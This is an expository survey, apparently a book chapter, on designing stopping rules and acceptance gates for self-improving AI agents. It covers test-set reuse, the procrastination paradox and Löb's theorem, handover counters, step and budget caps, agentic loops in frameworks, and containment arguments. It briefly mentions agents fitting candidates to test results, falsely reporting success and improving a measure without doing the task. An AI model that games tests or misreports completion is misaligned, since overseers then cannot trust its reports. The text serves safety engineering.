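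Later systems have higher reported scores. *Recursive Self-Improvement on a Budget* (2026) lists results of 56.7% and 78.3% for two of them on 60 SWE-bench tasks. But these systems used different language models from the original system, so the scores don't show how much of the progress came from better self-improvement.

The hyperagents mentioned earlier are a direct successor, and their runs also stop after a preset number of rounds. In *Hyperagents*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) set 80 rounds for coding, 100 for a combined run on paper review and robotics, and 50 for tests of whether an agent's rewritten procedure for generating changes transfers to other work. The agent is told how many rounds remain and can plan accordingly, but it doesn't choose when the run ends. The score on the full Polyglot benchmark rose from 8.4% to 26.7%, a gain similar to the earlier system's. Zhang, Zhao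 and colleagues say the results do not yet establish unbounded or self-accelerating improvement.

A designer can keep an archive of versions the agent may build on and also use a gate to control which version users get. The rule for entering the archive can be lenient if a version must pass a strict test before it is installed.

### How a test set wears out

Wu and colleagues' guarantee requires fresh results for every attempt, but most self-improving agents reuse the same test tasks. Sun, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?*, distinguish three causes of false acceptances in this setting. Choosing the best of several candidates favours lucky ones. Testing over many rounds creates more chances for a candidate to pass by luck. And once the agent has seen results on the test tasks, it can shape later candidates to fit them. Fresh tasks would remove only this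 last problem.

Sun and colleagues' gate, REUSE, shows the agent which candidate it accepted, if any, but withholds the scores. The agent can therefore learn about the test tasks only through the list of past decisions. Sun and colleagues count every possible list and divide the error budget among them. With eight candidates per round and three acceptances so far, there are about 660 million possible lists by round 200, so each comparison gets a tiny share of the budget.

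Their formula for the smallest gain that a test can reliably detect is √(2dL/n), where n is the number of test tasks, d is the share on which the two versions disagree, and L is the natural logarithm of 2 divided by the error allowance. The smallest detectable gain grows over the series because the error allowance shrinks. With 2,000 tasks, 10% disagreement and a 5% error budget, it rises from 2.7 percentage points in the first round to 6.3 in round 200, after three acceptances. With 10,000 tasks, it rises from 1.2 to 2.8 points.

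Sun and colleagues tested REUSE on a program that classifies land by forest cover. In each of 30 runs, a small language model proposed up to eight changes per round for 200 rounds. With 2,000 test examples, a gate that always took the best-scoring candidate accepted about 390 changes, 75 of them falsely. A rule modelled on how the Darwin Gödel Machine chooses parents accepted about 190, 34 of them falsely. REUSE accepted about 96, and all of them were improvements on separate data.

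The final performance was almost the same, though. The program gained 7.04 points when the gate took the best-scoring candidate and 7.02 with REUSE. Gao and colleagues' agents showed a similar pattern. Keeping every higher-scoring version ended only 1.2 points behind TRUST on average, and ahead of it in two of the six settings. This evidence suggests that a strict gate improves the final score less than it improves the intermediate versions. It is most useful if people rely on each installed version, or if a bad change could do harm that the test doesn't measure. Sun and colleagues haven't yet tested their gate on coding agents.

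### Three reasons to end the series

A designer can end a series of self-changes when the series has used up its error budget, when the likely gain from the next test doesn't justify the resources it would take, or when the test set can no longer detect the remaining gains.

*The budget is spent.* The schedule in the table never runs out, because every later attempt gets a smaller allowance, so a designer who uses it also has to set a maximum number of attempts. If that number is known from the start, dividing the budget evenly is simpler. With ten attempts and δ = 0.05, each attempt requires evidence of 200, which is a lower threshold than the table's schedule sets from the third attempt on. Starting again with a new 5% budget weakens the guarantee, because two such series together can have up to a 10% chance of a false acceptance.

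Biswa Sengupta's *Self-Evolving Agents with Anytime-Valid Certificates* (2026) builds such an ending into an agent called SEA. Its gate adapts Wu and colleagues' method. Once the error budget runs out, the gate keeps the current version whatever the agent proposes. The agent may still exploit the test, and each accepted change can alter the conditions under which the gate tests the next one. SEA corrects for the second effect, but Sengupta doesn't prove that the combination is safe.

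Waiting for acceptances to stop by themselves is not a usable rule for ending the series. Wu and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, a gate of their type accepts only finitely many changes. For tests of 512 results, however, their upper bound on the average number of acceptances is 0.05 × 2^512, and the proof does not show which acceptance is the last.

The series should end when the next test costs more than its expected gain. This is Pandora's rule again, with the cost of the test as the fee. Suppose each paired result costs $0.10, each percentage point of improvement is worth $5,000, and half of the candidates are real improvements. A test that confirms 80% of those improvements has a 40% chance of producing a gain. For one-point gains, the expected value is $2,000 and the paired test with 15,700 results costs $1,570, so it is just worth running. For half-point gains, the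 expected value falls to $1,000 and the cost rises to about $6,300, so the series should end. With the generous bound of 203,000 results, even the one-point test would cost $20,300, so a designer should look for a more efficient test before ending the series.

A gate can apply this rule by requiring a minimum gain. *A Theory of Reliable Self-Evolution for Agent Harnesses* (2026), which first appeared as *Safe Harness Self-Evolution*, analyses a gate that accepts a change only if it can confirm an improvement of at least γ. Unless its error estimates fail, the gate accepts nothing once the agent's true score is within γ of the maximum. If γ is two percentage points and the agent starts at 20%, the gate can accept at most 40 changes on a fixed set of goals. However, the agent may stop improving much earlier, and the designer can only estimate its true score.

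*The test set is worn out.* Before each round, the designer can use Sun and colleagues' formula to calculate the smallest gain the test set can detect. If that is 6.3 points and recent gains have been about two points, further rounds on the same tasks are unlikely to confirm an improvement. The designer can end the series or pay for new test tasks. If the agent has seen its score on every task, the formula no longer applies, and the set may wear out much sooner.

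The final record should give the reason for ending the series and shouldn't list rejected candidates as failures. For example, the gate in Wu and colleagues' training run rejected the second candidate, which was 0.04 points more accurate on a separate set of images than the version the gate kept.

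## Handing a task to later versions without putting it off forever

When an agent replaces itself with a later version, that version inherits any unfinished work. An agent that trusts its successors may therefore leave a task to them, and if every version does this, the task never gets done. Researchers at MIRI studied this problem in agents that act on formal proofs, where one can find the exact step at which the reasoning fails.

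### A button that nobody presses

*Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence* (Fallenstein and Soares, 2014) describes an agent whose only goal is for a button to be pressed at some point. Pressing this button is worth the same at any time, unlike pressing the button with a growing payoff. At each step, the agent can press the button or do nothing. If it does nothing, the next version has the same code and faces the same choice.

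Suppose each version presses unless it can prove that a later version will. Suppose also that each version trusts the next one's proofs, so that it treats anything the next version has proved as true. Version 1 can then reason as follows:

1. If I wait, version 2 will face the same choice under the same rule.
2. Version 2 will either press or wait, and it will wait only if it has proved that a still later version will press.
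3. If version 2 presses, the goal is met.
4. If version 2 waits, its proof is correct, so a still later version presses and the goal is also met.
5. Either way, a later version presses. I have the proof I need, so I can wait.

Version 2 can reason in the same way about version 3, and so on, so every version waits and none presses the button. Fallenstein and Soares call this the *procrastination paradox*, by analogy with a person who always plans to do a task later.

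The faulty step is the fourth. Version 2's proof relies on version 3, which relies on version 4, and so on without end. Let P(n) be the statement "version n or a later one presses". The reasoning shows only that, for every n, P(n) holds if P(n+1) does. An induction also needs a base case, which here would be a version that presses regardless of what it expects from the others, and there is no such version. If no version ever presses, P(n) is false for every n, but all the "if" statements are still true, so they can't show that any version presses. Trusting version 2's proof hides this gap, because version 1 then treats P(2) as established.

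### Löb's theorem

It seems reasonable for an agent to trust proofs in a system that it already uses. A theorem that Martin Löb published in 1955 shows why this goes wrong. Let T be a formal system, meaning a set of axioms and rules of proof, that includes ordinary arithmetic. *Löb's theorem* states that, for any statement P:

> If T proves "if T proves P, then P is true", then T proves P.

In other words, a system can prove that its own proofs of P are reliable only if it can already prove P. The proof uses a self-referential sentence L, which states "if T proves L, then P is true". (L can refer to itself by much the same trick as the self-printing instruction in the discussion of gates.) Suppose T proves "if T proves P, then P is true".

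1. If T proved L, T could also prove that it proves L, because a program can check a proof line by line. From these two statements, T could prove P.
2. T can carry out this reasoning itself, so it proves "if T proves L, then T proves P".
3. Combined with the starting assumption, this gives a proof in T of "if T proves L, then P is true". But that sentence is L, so T proves L.
4. By the first step, T then proves P.

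If P is "0 = 1", claiming that P is true whenever T proves it amounts to claiming that T never proves a contradiction. A system that proves its own consistency therefore also proves that 0 = 1, which is Gödel's second incompleteness theorem.

Fallenstein and Soares apply the theorem to an agent with a default action. The agent takes a different action only if it receives a proof in T that the action is at least as good as the default. Suppose it considers a successor that works the same way and also uses T. The successor looks safe because it will take either its own default action or one for which it has received such a proof.

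The agent doesn't know in advance which action the successor will choose, so to approve the successor it has to prove, for each action, that if T proves the action is at least as good as the default, then it is. By Löb's theorem, T can prove this only if it also proves that *every* action is at least as good as the default, including deleting all the user's files. T would then be useless as a safeguard, so with any useful T the agent can't approve the successor by this argument. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff described this *Löbian obstacle* in 2013. Fallenstein and Soares note that it also affects the Gödel machine.

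Other kinds of formal reasoning have the same difficulty. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) shows that several standard logics of knowledge and belief, used in many models of agents in game theory and computer science, become inconsistent once they allow self-referential sentences. The paper proposes two logics that avoid this. *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* (2013) explains why self-modification is harder than approving a single decision. The agent has to affirm in advance every judgement its successor might make, and it can't do this even for its own present reasoning.

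### Too little trust or too much

Fallenstein and Soares show that an agent of this kind fails in one of two ways, depending on how much its proof system can prove about its own soundness.

| Proof system | What happens to the button | What happens to a harmless rewrite |
|---|---|---|
| Includes an axiom that its own proofs are right | Every version can prove that waiting is fine, so nobody presses | The agent can approve it, but can also approve harmful ones |
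| ZFC, the usual axioms of set theory, with no such axiom | The agent can't prove that waiting is fine, so it presses at once | The agent can't approve it |

In the bottom row, the agent presses the button because it can't trust a successor. Fallenstein and Soares therefore describe this obstacle as "the way that ZFC solves the procrastination paradox". Anyone who removes it has to check that the agent doesn't start postponing its work again.

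### An endless chain of trust

One attempted repair is to give each version a different proof system. Each system proves that the next is *sound*, meaning that everything the next system proves is true, so no system has to prove its own soundness. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff found an infinite series of such systems that is free of contradictions.

However, a theorem by Herreshoff, Benja Fallenstein and Stuart Armstrong, which Yudkowsky (2013) wrote up, shows that every such series has a serious defect. If each system extends ordinary arithmetic and proves the next one sound, all of them have only nonstandard models.

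A model of a system is a collection of objects for which all its axioms are true. The standard model of arithmetic contains only the ordinary numbers 0, 1, 2 and so on. A nonstandard model also contains extra numbers, each larger than every ordinary one. If a system has only nonstandard models, then something it proves is false of the ordinary numbers, even if the system never contradicts itself. For example, it might prove that somebody presses the button at some step, when every such step in its models has an extra number. An agent that goes through steps 1, 2, 3 and so on never reaches such a step.

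The button example shows how such a false theorem arises. If each version has its own system from the series, it can go through the five steps above, because its system proves that the next one is sound. Each version therefore proves that a later one will press the button, and waits. None of them ever presses it, so each system has proved something false. Yudkowsky calls this result the "Procrastination Theorem". *Vingean Reflection*, a summary of a MIRI workshop, also reports that an agent using Yudkowsky and Herreshoff's series puts off its goal forever.

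*An infinitely descending sequence of sound theories each proving the next consistent* (Fallenstein, 2013) avoids the defect by requiring less trust. Each system in the sequence proves only that the next one is *consistent*, meaning free of contradictions. That is enough to trust the next system's proofs of statements such as "the agent never deletes the archive", as long as a program can check what happens at each step. If the statement were false, the agent would delete the archive at some step, and the next system could confirm this by calculation, contradicting its own proof. A consistent system therefore can't prove such a statement unless it is true.

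Fallenstein builds the series by adding one axiom to arithmetic for each version n: if the number n does not encode a proof of a contradiction in ZFC, then the next system is consistent. A program can check any particular n, so each system proves the next one consistent, provided that ZFC is consistent. Löb's theorem doesn't apply to the series because arithmetic can't prove that *no* number encodes such a contradiction, and so can't prove that every system in the series proves the next one consistent.

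The method doesn't work for "somebody eventually presses the button", because no single step can show that this statement is false. An agent can therefore use the method to pass a prohibition down an endless line of versions, but not a duty without a deadline. The method does work for "somebody presses the button by step 100", because a program can check all 100 steps.

### Why probabilities don't solve it

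Fallenstein and Soares report that the paradox arises in almost the same form in a probabilistic system by Paul Christiano and colleagues, even though Löb's theorem concerns proofs.

A simpler setup uses a *reflective oracle*, an imaginary device that answers questions about how likely a program is to produce a given output, even if the program itself consults the oracle. Version n consults the oracle about the probability that some later version will press the button. If that probability is below 1, version n has to press. If it is exactly 1, waiting loses nothing, so version n can either press or wait.

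Suppose b(n) were below 1 for some n. Then b(n + 1) would also be below 1, because any press that counts towards b(n + 1) also counts towards b(n). Version n would then have to press, which would make b(n) equal to 1, a contradiction. So b(n) is 1 for every n. But then no version has to press, and the oracle can give a(n) = 0 for all of them, in which case none ever presses even though each is certain that a later one will.

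The oracle's answers only have to be consistent with one another. b(1) is 1 because b(2) is 1, b(2) is 1 because b(3) is 1, and so on, so the chain again has no base case. The answers would also be consistent if every version pressed the button, but nothing in the set-up favours that outcome.

### A last version that has to act

A known deadline keeps versions from putting the task off forever. If the button stops working after step 100 and every version knows this, version 100 can't leave the press to a later one, so it has to press the button if no earlier version has. Earlier versions may still wait, but they can now correctly expect the button to be pressed. However, they may all wait until the final step, which leaves no time to recover from a failure. The versions also have to know about the deadline, because if a step cap ends the run without warning, the button may still be unpressed.

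A counter prevents endless delay without a fixed date. Suppose the first version starts with a counter of three. A version can hand the unfinished task only to a successor with a lower counter, and a version at zero has to do the task itself.

| Counter | What the version may do | Why somebody presses |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Press | It has no other choice |
| 1 | Press, or hand over at 0 | A successor at 0 has to press |
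| 2 | Press, or hand over at 1 or 0 | Somebody presses from either of those values |
| 3 | Press, or hand over at 2, 1 or 0 | Somebody presses from any of those values |

The proof starts with the version at zero and works upwards, so each row relies only on rows already proved. There can be at most three handovers. If each version must also press or hand over within two hours, one of them presses within eight hours.

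A handover rule is *well-founded*, in the mathematical sense, if it allows no infinite sequence of handovers. A whole-number counter that falls at every handover meets this condition, because it can fall only a finite number of times before reaching zero. A counter that each version may halve does not, because it can go from 3 to 1.5 to 0.75 forever without reaching zero. The rule also fails if a successor can reset the counter or a version can pass it on unchanged. The first version can pick any whole number to start from after looking at the task, so the designer doesn't have to choose one.

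Fallenstein and Soares describe a similar countdown built into the proof systems. T0 is ZFC, and each higher system adds axioms stating that whatever the system below it proves is true. A version using T3 can therefore trust a successor that uses T2. In the button example, the versions using T3, T2 and T1 may wait. The version using T0 can't prove that another version with the same system would press the button, so it presses it.

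This countdown also limits self-improvement. An agent that starts with T7 can justify only seven rewrites in this way, and each successor uses a weaker system. Fallenstein and Soares don't consider the countdown a satisfactory solution. A designer who only wants to prevent endless postponement can instead lower the counter just for handovers that leave the task undone. Once the task is done, the agent can keep changing itself without using up the counter, although those changes still need a gate.

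### Making delay worth less

With discounting, a late press is no longer as good as an early one. Suppose a press now is worth 1 and each step of delay multiplies its value by 0.99. Waiting is then worth at most 0.99, so the agent presses immediately unless waiting brings some other benefit.

Discounting also prevents the false certainty in the oracle example. If nobody ever presses, the value each version expects must be 0.99 times what the next one expects. Since no value can exceed 1, tracing this through 100 versions limits the first version's value to 0.99^100, or about 0.37, and tracing it through 459 limits it to 0.01. The limit approaches zero as more versions are included, so the value must be zero, and a version can no longer expect a benefit from a press that never happens.

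For agents that use proofs, Fallenstein and Soares combine discounting with Fallenstein's infinite series. Discounting limits the possible gains after any step, so a program can check step by step the claim that one action is at least as good as another. The agent can trust its successors' proofs of such claims, which lets it justify an unlimited number of rewrites. But the designer has to accept a changed goal, with the drawbacks of discounting described earlier.

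An agent that accounts for the risk of a failed handover also has a reason to press now, even if it doesn't mind delay. If each handover has a 1% chance of losing the task, leaving the press to a successor gives at most a 99% chance of success.

### Trust based on expected utility

In *Understanding Trust*, Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025) study trust without formal proofs. They define an earlier version as trusting a later one if it wouldn't prefer to modify it when given the opportunity. They start from Armstrong's observation that Löb's theorem doesn't hold for probabilistic reasoning. This removes the obstacle that the theorem creates, but it doesn't show when an agent will trust its successors.

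Their agents use *updateless decision theory*, which picks the action that the agent would have wanted to commit to before it knew what situation it would face. In one form of the theory, a single calculation chooses the response to every possible situation. If payoffs depend only on how the agent behaves, it never has a reason to prefer a plan that includes changing itself, because some plan without a self-change leads to the same behaviour. Demski and colleagues find this result unsatisfying, because all the decisions come from one calculation and no version really has to trust another.

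In a more realistic form, the agent chooses one action at a time, but it can then fail to coordinate with itself. Suppose it twice chooses between a green and a red button, and forgets its first choice before making the second. It receives $10 for choosing green both times, $5 for choosing red both times, and nothing otherwise. If it thinks its other choice is probably red, it chooses red too and may end up with $5. An agent with this problem could gain by rewriting itself.

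Demski and colleagues prove that such an agent never strictly prefers a self-change if five assumptions hold. One rules out certain coordination problems, and another limits each self-change to altering the agent's response to one situation. They consider a third rather strong, because the agent has to know how good its later choice will be without knowing what it will choose. They compare this to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you find it.

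An unsigned follow-up, *Tiling Without Omniscience Dynamizing Faith in Joint Argmax*, replaces this exact knowledge with an estimate. If the estimate is wrong by at most ε and the other assumptions hold, a self-change can look better than the best alternative by at most ε. The paper also argues that for a suitable learning agent, the average error approaches zero over time. The agent could still make a bad decision on a particular occasion, because errors that keep getting rarer can average out to zero without ever stopping.

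Even if their assumptions hold, these theorems don't guarantee that any version does the task. They show when an agent has no reason to change its successor, but the successor may also wait. In the oracle example, every version is certain that the button will be pressed, so it has no reason to modify the next one. Demski and colleagues also expect that realistic theorems will still have to limit self-changes, because a learning agent can't observe the full consequences of an infinite chain of changes in finite time. They say such results have "a long way to go" before they can offer significant practical advice.

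### Handovers between actual agents

Current self-improving agents seldom rely on formal proof, so Löb's theorem doesn't stop them from adopting a new version. Fallenstein and Soares accept that using formal logic to reason about the physical world is unrealistic. But they expect self-improving agents to use formal logic when they need to be very confident about a property of a successor's code, and they think similar problems will probably appear in other frameworks. The probabilistic versions of the paradox support this last claim, although they too describe idealised agents.

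A language-model agent might end every session with a note to fix a failing test next time. This resembles the procrastination paradox, but the model may write the note because such notes are common in its training data, or because it has run out of time, without having concluded anything about its successor. Neither Fallenstein and Soares nor Demski and colleagues tested language models, so their results don't show how often real agents postpone work in this way.

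Although no actual series of versions is infinite, the paradox would matter for an agent that plans as if there will always be another version. If somebody ends the run after 1,000 handovers, the task is left undone, even though each version expected a later one to do it. An agent that expects the run to end at some unknown point has a reason to act earlier, just as it does when a handover may fail.

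Later versions also inherit claims that work is finished. *Vingean Reflection* describes an agent that proves a difficult statement, writes it in a notebook, and reads the note a week later. Because of Löb's theorem, the agent can conclude that it once proved the statement but not that the statement is true. Language-model agents don't face this barrier and can accept the note, which is risky if nobody has checked the work, as Cuadron and Gupta's coding chains showed. A handover note should therefore include a check that the next version can rerun. A comment on *Vingean Reflection* proposes a similar requirement for formal agents, that for every decision some particular version must have done the verification itself.

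Suppose a coding agent leaves a temporary fix in a payment system and plans to replace it later. The handover record can contain the unfinished task, a test that fails while the temporary fix is in place, and a counter that starts at three. A program outside the agent lowers the counter by one each time a version ends with the test still failing, and the agent cannot reset the counter by modifying itself. When the counter reaches zero, the outside program gives the current version no other work until the test passes.

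An agent can always press a button, but it may find that it can't replace the temporary fix. The version that has the task when the counter reaches zero therefore also needs a time limit, after which the program reports the task as unfinished and asks a person to decide. The counter can then guarantee that the agent stops postponing the task, but not that it succeeds.

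## Setting limits that do not depend on the agent's judgement

Any of the earlier rules can fail, so a designer also needs limits that end the run whatever the agent concludes. A time limit can do this despite the halting problem, because stopping a program after a fixed time doesn't require predicting whether it would finish.

The drawback of a time limit is that it doesn't distinguish a slow program from an endless one. In 1989, Heiner Marxen and Jürgen Buntrock found a Turing machine (a very simple model of a computer) that has only five working states but runs for 47,176,870 steps before it halts, an example mentioned in *Superintelligence cannot be contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2016). A cap of ten million steps would stop this machine too early, and the step count would not show that it was going to halt.

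### Two ways to guarantee an end

The simpler way is to set a hard limit. If the surrounding program allows an agent 50 turns and ends any turn after two minutes, the run lasts at most 100 minutes. The designer needs both limits, because a cap of 50 turns cannot end the run if a command on turn 3 never returns.

The other way to prove that a loop stops is to find a quantity that must fall on every pass and can't fall forever. Turing described this method in 1949. For example, an agent might have to translate ten files, with up to three attempts at each. After a third failure, the program records the file as failed and moves on. The quantity is then 3 × (files left − 1) + attempts left for the current file, or zero when no files are left.

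| Event | Files left | Attempts left | Number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 10 | 3 | 30 |
| First attempt fails | 10 | 2 | 29 |
| Second attempt succeeds | 9 | 3 | 27 |
| Next file succeeds at once | 8 | 3 | 24 |

Every attempt, successful or not, lowers this number by at least one, so the loop ends after at most 30 attempts. Each attempt still needs its own time limit. The proof fails if the agent can add files to the list, because each new file raises the number by three. The designer could allow five additions and add four to the number for each unused addition. Each addition then lowers the total by one, and the loop ends within 50 passes.

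This kind of loop ends with every file either translated or recorded as failed, while a hard limit might leave seven files untouched. But the proof depends on the designer's understanding of the code. A hard limit still works if that understanding is wrong, so it makes sense to use both.

### Loops that only the model can end

In *When Agents Do Not Stop*, Hou, Wang and colleagues (2026) looked for agents prone to an *infinite agentic loop*, a failure in which a path that feeds back on itself keeps triggering model calls, tool calls, other agents or workflow steps without an effective condition for ending. All agents loop, so by this definition looping is a fault only when nothing reliably ends it.

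One of their examples comes from Bisheng, an open-source project, in code that connects to the models of the company Moonshot:

1. The program sends the conversation to the model.
2. It reads a field in the reply that gives the reason the reply ended.
3. If the reason is a request for a web search, the program adds the request and a tool message to the conversation.
4. It sends the longer conversation to the model and starts again.

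The loop ends only when a reply requests no tool. The code's break statement exits only the inner loop over tool requests, so the outer loop continues. There is no cap on searches and no timeout.

Each round of such a loop processes more tokens than the last, because it sends the whole conversation again. If the conversation starts at 1,000 tokens and grows by 1,000 per round, ten rounds process 55,000 tokens and a hundred rounds process about 5 million, which is about 92 times as many.

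Agent frameworks often create these loops through settings, so searching the source code for the word "while" would miss many of them. Hou and colleagues' scanner, IAL-Scan, instead translates code written for eight frameworks into one common description and uses it to build a graph. The graph's nodes include loops, model calls, tool calls and stored data, and its arrows show what can lead to what. It also includes an arrow for a tool that one file registers and another triggers.

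The scanner then looks for groups of nodes in which every node can reach every other, and for single nodes that lead back to themselves. It keeps a loop if an agent can enter it and repeating it makes costly calls or adds to stored data. Last, it checks whether a limit covers the path. An exit that depends on the model's output, like the one in Bisheng, doesn't count as a limit.

The scanner found 340 candidates in 6,549 projects. A language model filtered them down to 74 reports, and Hou and colleagues confirmed 68 of those by reading the code. The 68 failures were in 47 projects, or about 0.7% of the total. The true share is probably higher, since a comparison with two other detection methods turned up seven failures the scanner had missed. A confirmed failure means only that the code allows an endless loop. The researchers didn't watch any of these agents run, so their figures don't show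 how often such loops occur in use or how much money they waste.

The most common pattern, with 17 cases, was retrying without a limit. LiteRAG, for example, asks a model for a plan until it gets one it can read and accept. It ignores reading errors and asks again, so it keeps running as long as the model produces malformed plans. Another 16 cases were loops of tool calls, and 14 were conversations among several agents with no limit on turns.

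### A limit has to cover the whole repeated path

Most frameworks offer limits. LangChain, for example, has a maximum number of iterations, and OpenAI's Agents SDK raises an error when a run exceeds its maximum number of turns. Hou and colleagues found that developers leave such limits out, switch them off or attach them to the wrong part of the loop.

Suppose a writing agent has a cap of ten turns per run, and a second model evaluates each draft and sends it back if it isn't good enough. Each returned draft starts a new run with ten new turns, so the system can run forever even though every run stays within the cap. To guarantee that the system stops, there must also be a limit on how many times the cycle of writing and evaluating can repeat.

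Limits on separate parts of a system multiply, so the total can be far larger than any one of them. Suppose a task goes to four helper agents, each with 20 turns, and the program attempts the model call in each turn up to five times. That allows 4 × 20 × 5 = 400 calls, or 480 if the setting means five retries after the first attempt. If each helper can also start four helpers with the same limits, there are 20 agents and, at five attempts per turn, 2,000 calls. If those helpers can start helpers too, with no limit on depth, the number of calls is unlimited.

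A single budget for the whole task avoids this multiplication. Every model call, including retries and calls by helpers at any depth, subtracts one from the same counter. The program has to subtract before the call starts. Otherwise four helpers running at once could each read a count of one and all make a call. A spending limit works the same way. If the limit is $5.00 and the agent has spent $4.80, the program shouldn't start a call that could cost up to $0.50.

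It also helps to put the limit where a reviewer can find it. All six of the scanner's false alarms were loops that had an effective limit in an obscure place, such as a framework's default setting or a counter outside the loop. A later developer could remove such a limit without noticing.

### What to count

The usual limits are caps on steps, time and money. A program can also end a run when the agent returns to an earlier state or when a measure of progress stops improving.

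| Rule | Catches | Misses |
|---|---|---|
| Cap on steps | Endless cycles of short actions | A single action that hangs, or a few very expensive ones |
| Cap on time | Hung commands and slow services | Many parallel calls in a short time |
| Cap on money | Long conversations and expensive models | A hung process that costs nothing |
| Repeated state | Exact cycles, often after a few rounds | Loops in which something changes each time |
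| No measurable progress | Long runs that achieve nothing | Agents that improve the measure without doing the task |

A repeated state proves that a program will loop forever only if the program is deterministic and nothing outside it changes. Agents rarely meet either condition. An agent that polls a build server may get "still running" nine times and "finished" the tenth time, so ending the run after three identical answers would be a mistake. In the Bisheng loop, by contrast, the full state never repeats because the conversation grows every round. The program would have to compare only the search requests, and even then the comparison would fail if the model reworded its query slightly each time.

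A rule that ends a run for lack of progress must define progress carefully. Suppose an agent starts with 30 failing tests, and the program ends the run after ten turns without progress. If progress means fewer failures than on the previous turn, the agent can alternate between five and six failures forever. If it means a new *lowest* number of failures, this can happen at most 30 times, so the run ends within 300 turns. That bound holds only because failures are counted in whole numbers. A score that goes from 0.5 to 0.75 to 0.875 and so on can set new records forever, so a rule based on it also needs a minimum gain.

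Even a well-worded progress rule will end some runs that were about to succeed, because an agent may have to rewrite a component for twenty turns before any test passes. It's best to treat the last two rules in the table as ways to end hopeless runs early, and to rely on the first three for the guarantee.

### Choosing the size of the cap

A designer can set the cap from the lengths of earlier successful runs. Suppose there are 199 of them, and the next task is of the same kind. If the next run would succeed, it is equally likely to take any of the 200 places when all the runs are ranked by length. A cap set at the length of the tenth-longest earlier success therefore has at most a 10 in 200, or 5%, chance of cutting off a run that would have succeeded.

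Whether 5% is too much depends on what the extra turns would cost. Suppose 300 of 1,000 runs are still going at turn 40. Raising the cap to 80 turns lets 15 of them succeed, after an average of 20 more turns, while the other 285 use all 40 extra turns. That is 11,700 extra turns for 15 successes, or 780 turns each. At $0.05 per turn, each extra success costs $39. Raising the cap is worthwhile only if a success is worth more than $39, which is the same comparison Pandora makes.

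If the record of earlier runs counts a run as successful because the agent said so, false completions will make the typical success look shorter than it is. The lengths should therefore come from runs that passed a completion check. A cap on the earlier runs also skews the record. If every run was capped at 40 turns, the record contains no longer successes, even if some runs would have succeeded with more turns. Giving a small random share of runs a much higher cap shows which successes the usual cap prevents. The designer should repeat this test when the model or the kind of task changes.

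### Reporting a run that reached its cap

Reaching a cap shows only that the budget ran out. When that happens, the program should run the completion check once more, because the agent may have finished without noticing. If the check doesn't pass, the program has to report the task as unfinished and state which limit ended the run, even if the agent reported success in its last message.

Runs that reach the cap also belong in the statistics. If 60 of 100 runs succeed, 20 fail and 20 reach the cap, the success rate is 60%. Leaving out the capped runs would raise it to 75%.

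The agent has no turns left at that point, so the surrounding program should save the files, the conversation, the list of remaining work and the results of the last check, so that a person or a later run can continue. It should also shut down whatever the agent started, such as test servers, helper agents, rented machines and scheduled jobs.

A cap can also cause damage by interrupting an action. If it ends a run halfway through moving records between two databases, some records may be in both and others in neither. One remedy is to check the cap only between actions and set a longer time limit to stop any action that hangs. Another is to use database operations that either finish completely or undo themselves.

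A task that has reached its turn cap should resume only if a person approves it or if the new run draws on the same overall budget. If a program automatically restarts every capped run with 50 new turns, the total number of turns has no limit.

### Would it help if every AI system had to halt?

*Superintelligence Cannot be Contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2021) makes a much larger claim about halting and safety. It argues that nobody can build a perfect safeguard for a superintelligence, a hypothetical AI far more capable than any human. Such a safeguard would have to block the AI's program whenever it was going to harm people and let it run otherwise.

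The proof by Alfonseca and colleagues uses a program that runs another program, T, and then does something harmful, so it does harm if and only if T halts. A procedure that could always tell whether a program will do harm could therefore solve the halting problem, which is unsolvable, so no such procedure exists. To apply this to a superintelligence, they assume that the AI could run any program and that it can harm people.

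*Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021), from Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, objects that the theorem concerns arbitrary programs, while engineers study particular ones, and that designers could build even a very capable AI so that it doesn't run arbitrary programs. Fox's *On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines* (2024) also disputes the result, arguing that Rice's theorem can't in general settle whether one can decide that a machine has a trait such as being contained.

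Alfonseca and colleagues anticipated part of this. They accept that some programs are predictable, but doubt that restricted programs could deal with problems such as epidemics and climate change. Their doubt may be justified for the narrow class of programs that engineers can fully verify today. It is a less convincing objection to a step limit, which restricts how long a program runs but not what it computes.

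The safeguard in Alfonseca and colleagues' proof must also let every harmless program run. As with the gates on self-changes, the proof therefore doesn't rule out a safeguard that blocks every program it can't show to be harmless. The researchers conclude that the best case in practice is a small error rate. In the 2016 version of their article, they note that people already run billions of programs without any proof of safety, though it isn't obvious that the same confidence would be justified for a superintelligence.

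Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2025), in *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment*, use the same theorems to propose that designers build AI systems that always halt. An ordinary neural network already does, because it performs a fixed amount of calculation for each input. A language model halts because the program around it limits the length of its output. Putting the model in an agent's loop removes the guarantee, and a global step counter restores it.

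They claim that guaranteed halting also makes other properties decidable, including *alignment*, which here means that every output passes a given test. This isn't quite right, because the claim also needs a limit on the inputs. The discussion of learning from a teacher used a program that outputs 1 on input t if some program P halts within t steps, and 0 otherwise. It halts on every input, but if the test forbids a 1, checking that every output passes would require finding out whether P ever halts. The neural networks in their example do have limited inputs, since an input of L bits can take only 2^L values. A fixed cap on steps also provides a limit, because a program can read only so much of its input in that many steps. A designer should therefore want a cap known in advance, not just a guarantee that the program eventually halts.

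Gumbau Mezquita objects that checking even one finite system can take an impossible amount of computation, and that a guarantee covering all possible finite systems is still undecidable. Undecidability matters little to someone who has to check one system on known hardware, but the amount of computation is a serious problem. Melo and colleagues admit that the checks may be intractable and suggest keeping the scale to something like 2^80, but a computer that performs a billion steps per second would need about 38 million years to perform 2^80 steps.

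Their more practical filter tests each output as it appears, rather than checking every possible output in advance, and substitutes a harmless one if the test fails. This works whenever both the model and the test halt. Somebody still has to write a test that recognises bad outputs, which they regard as the main difficulty.

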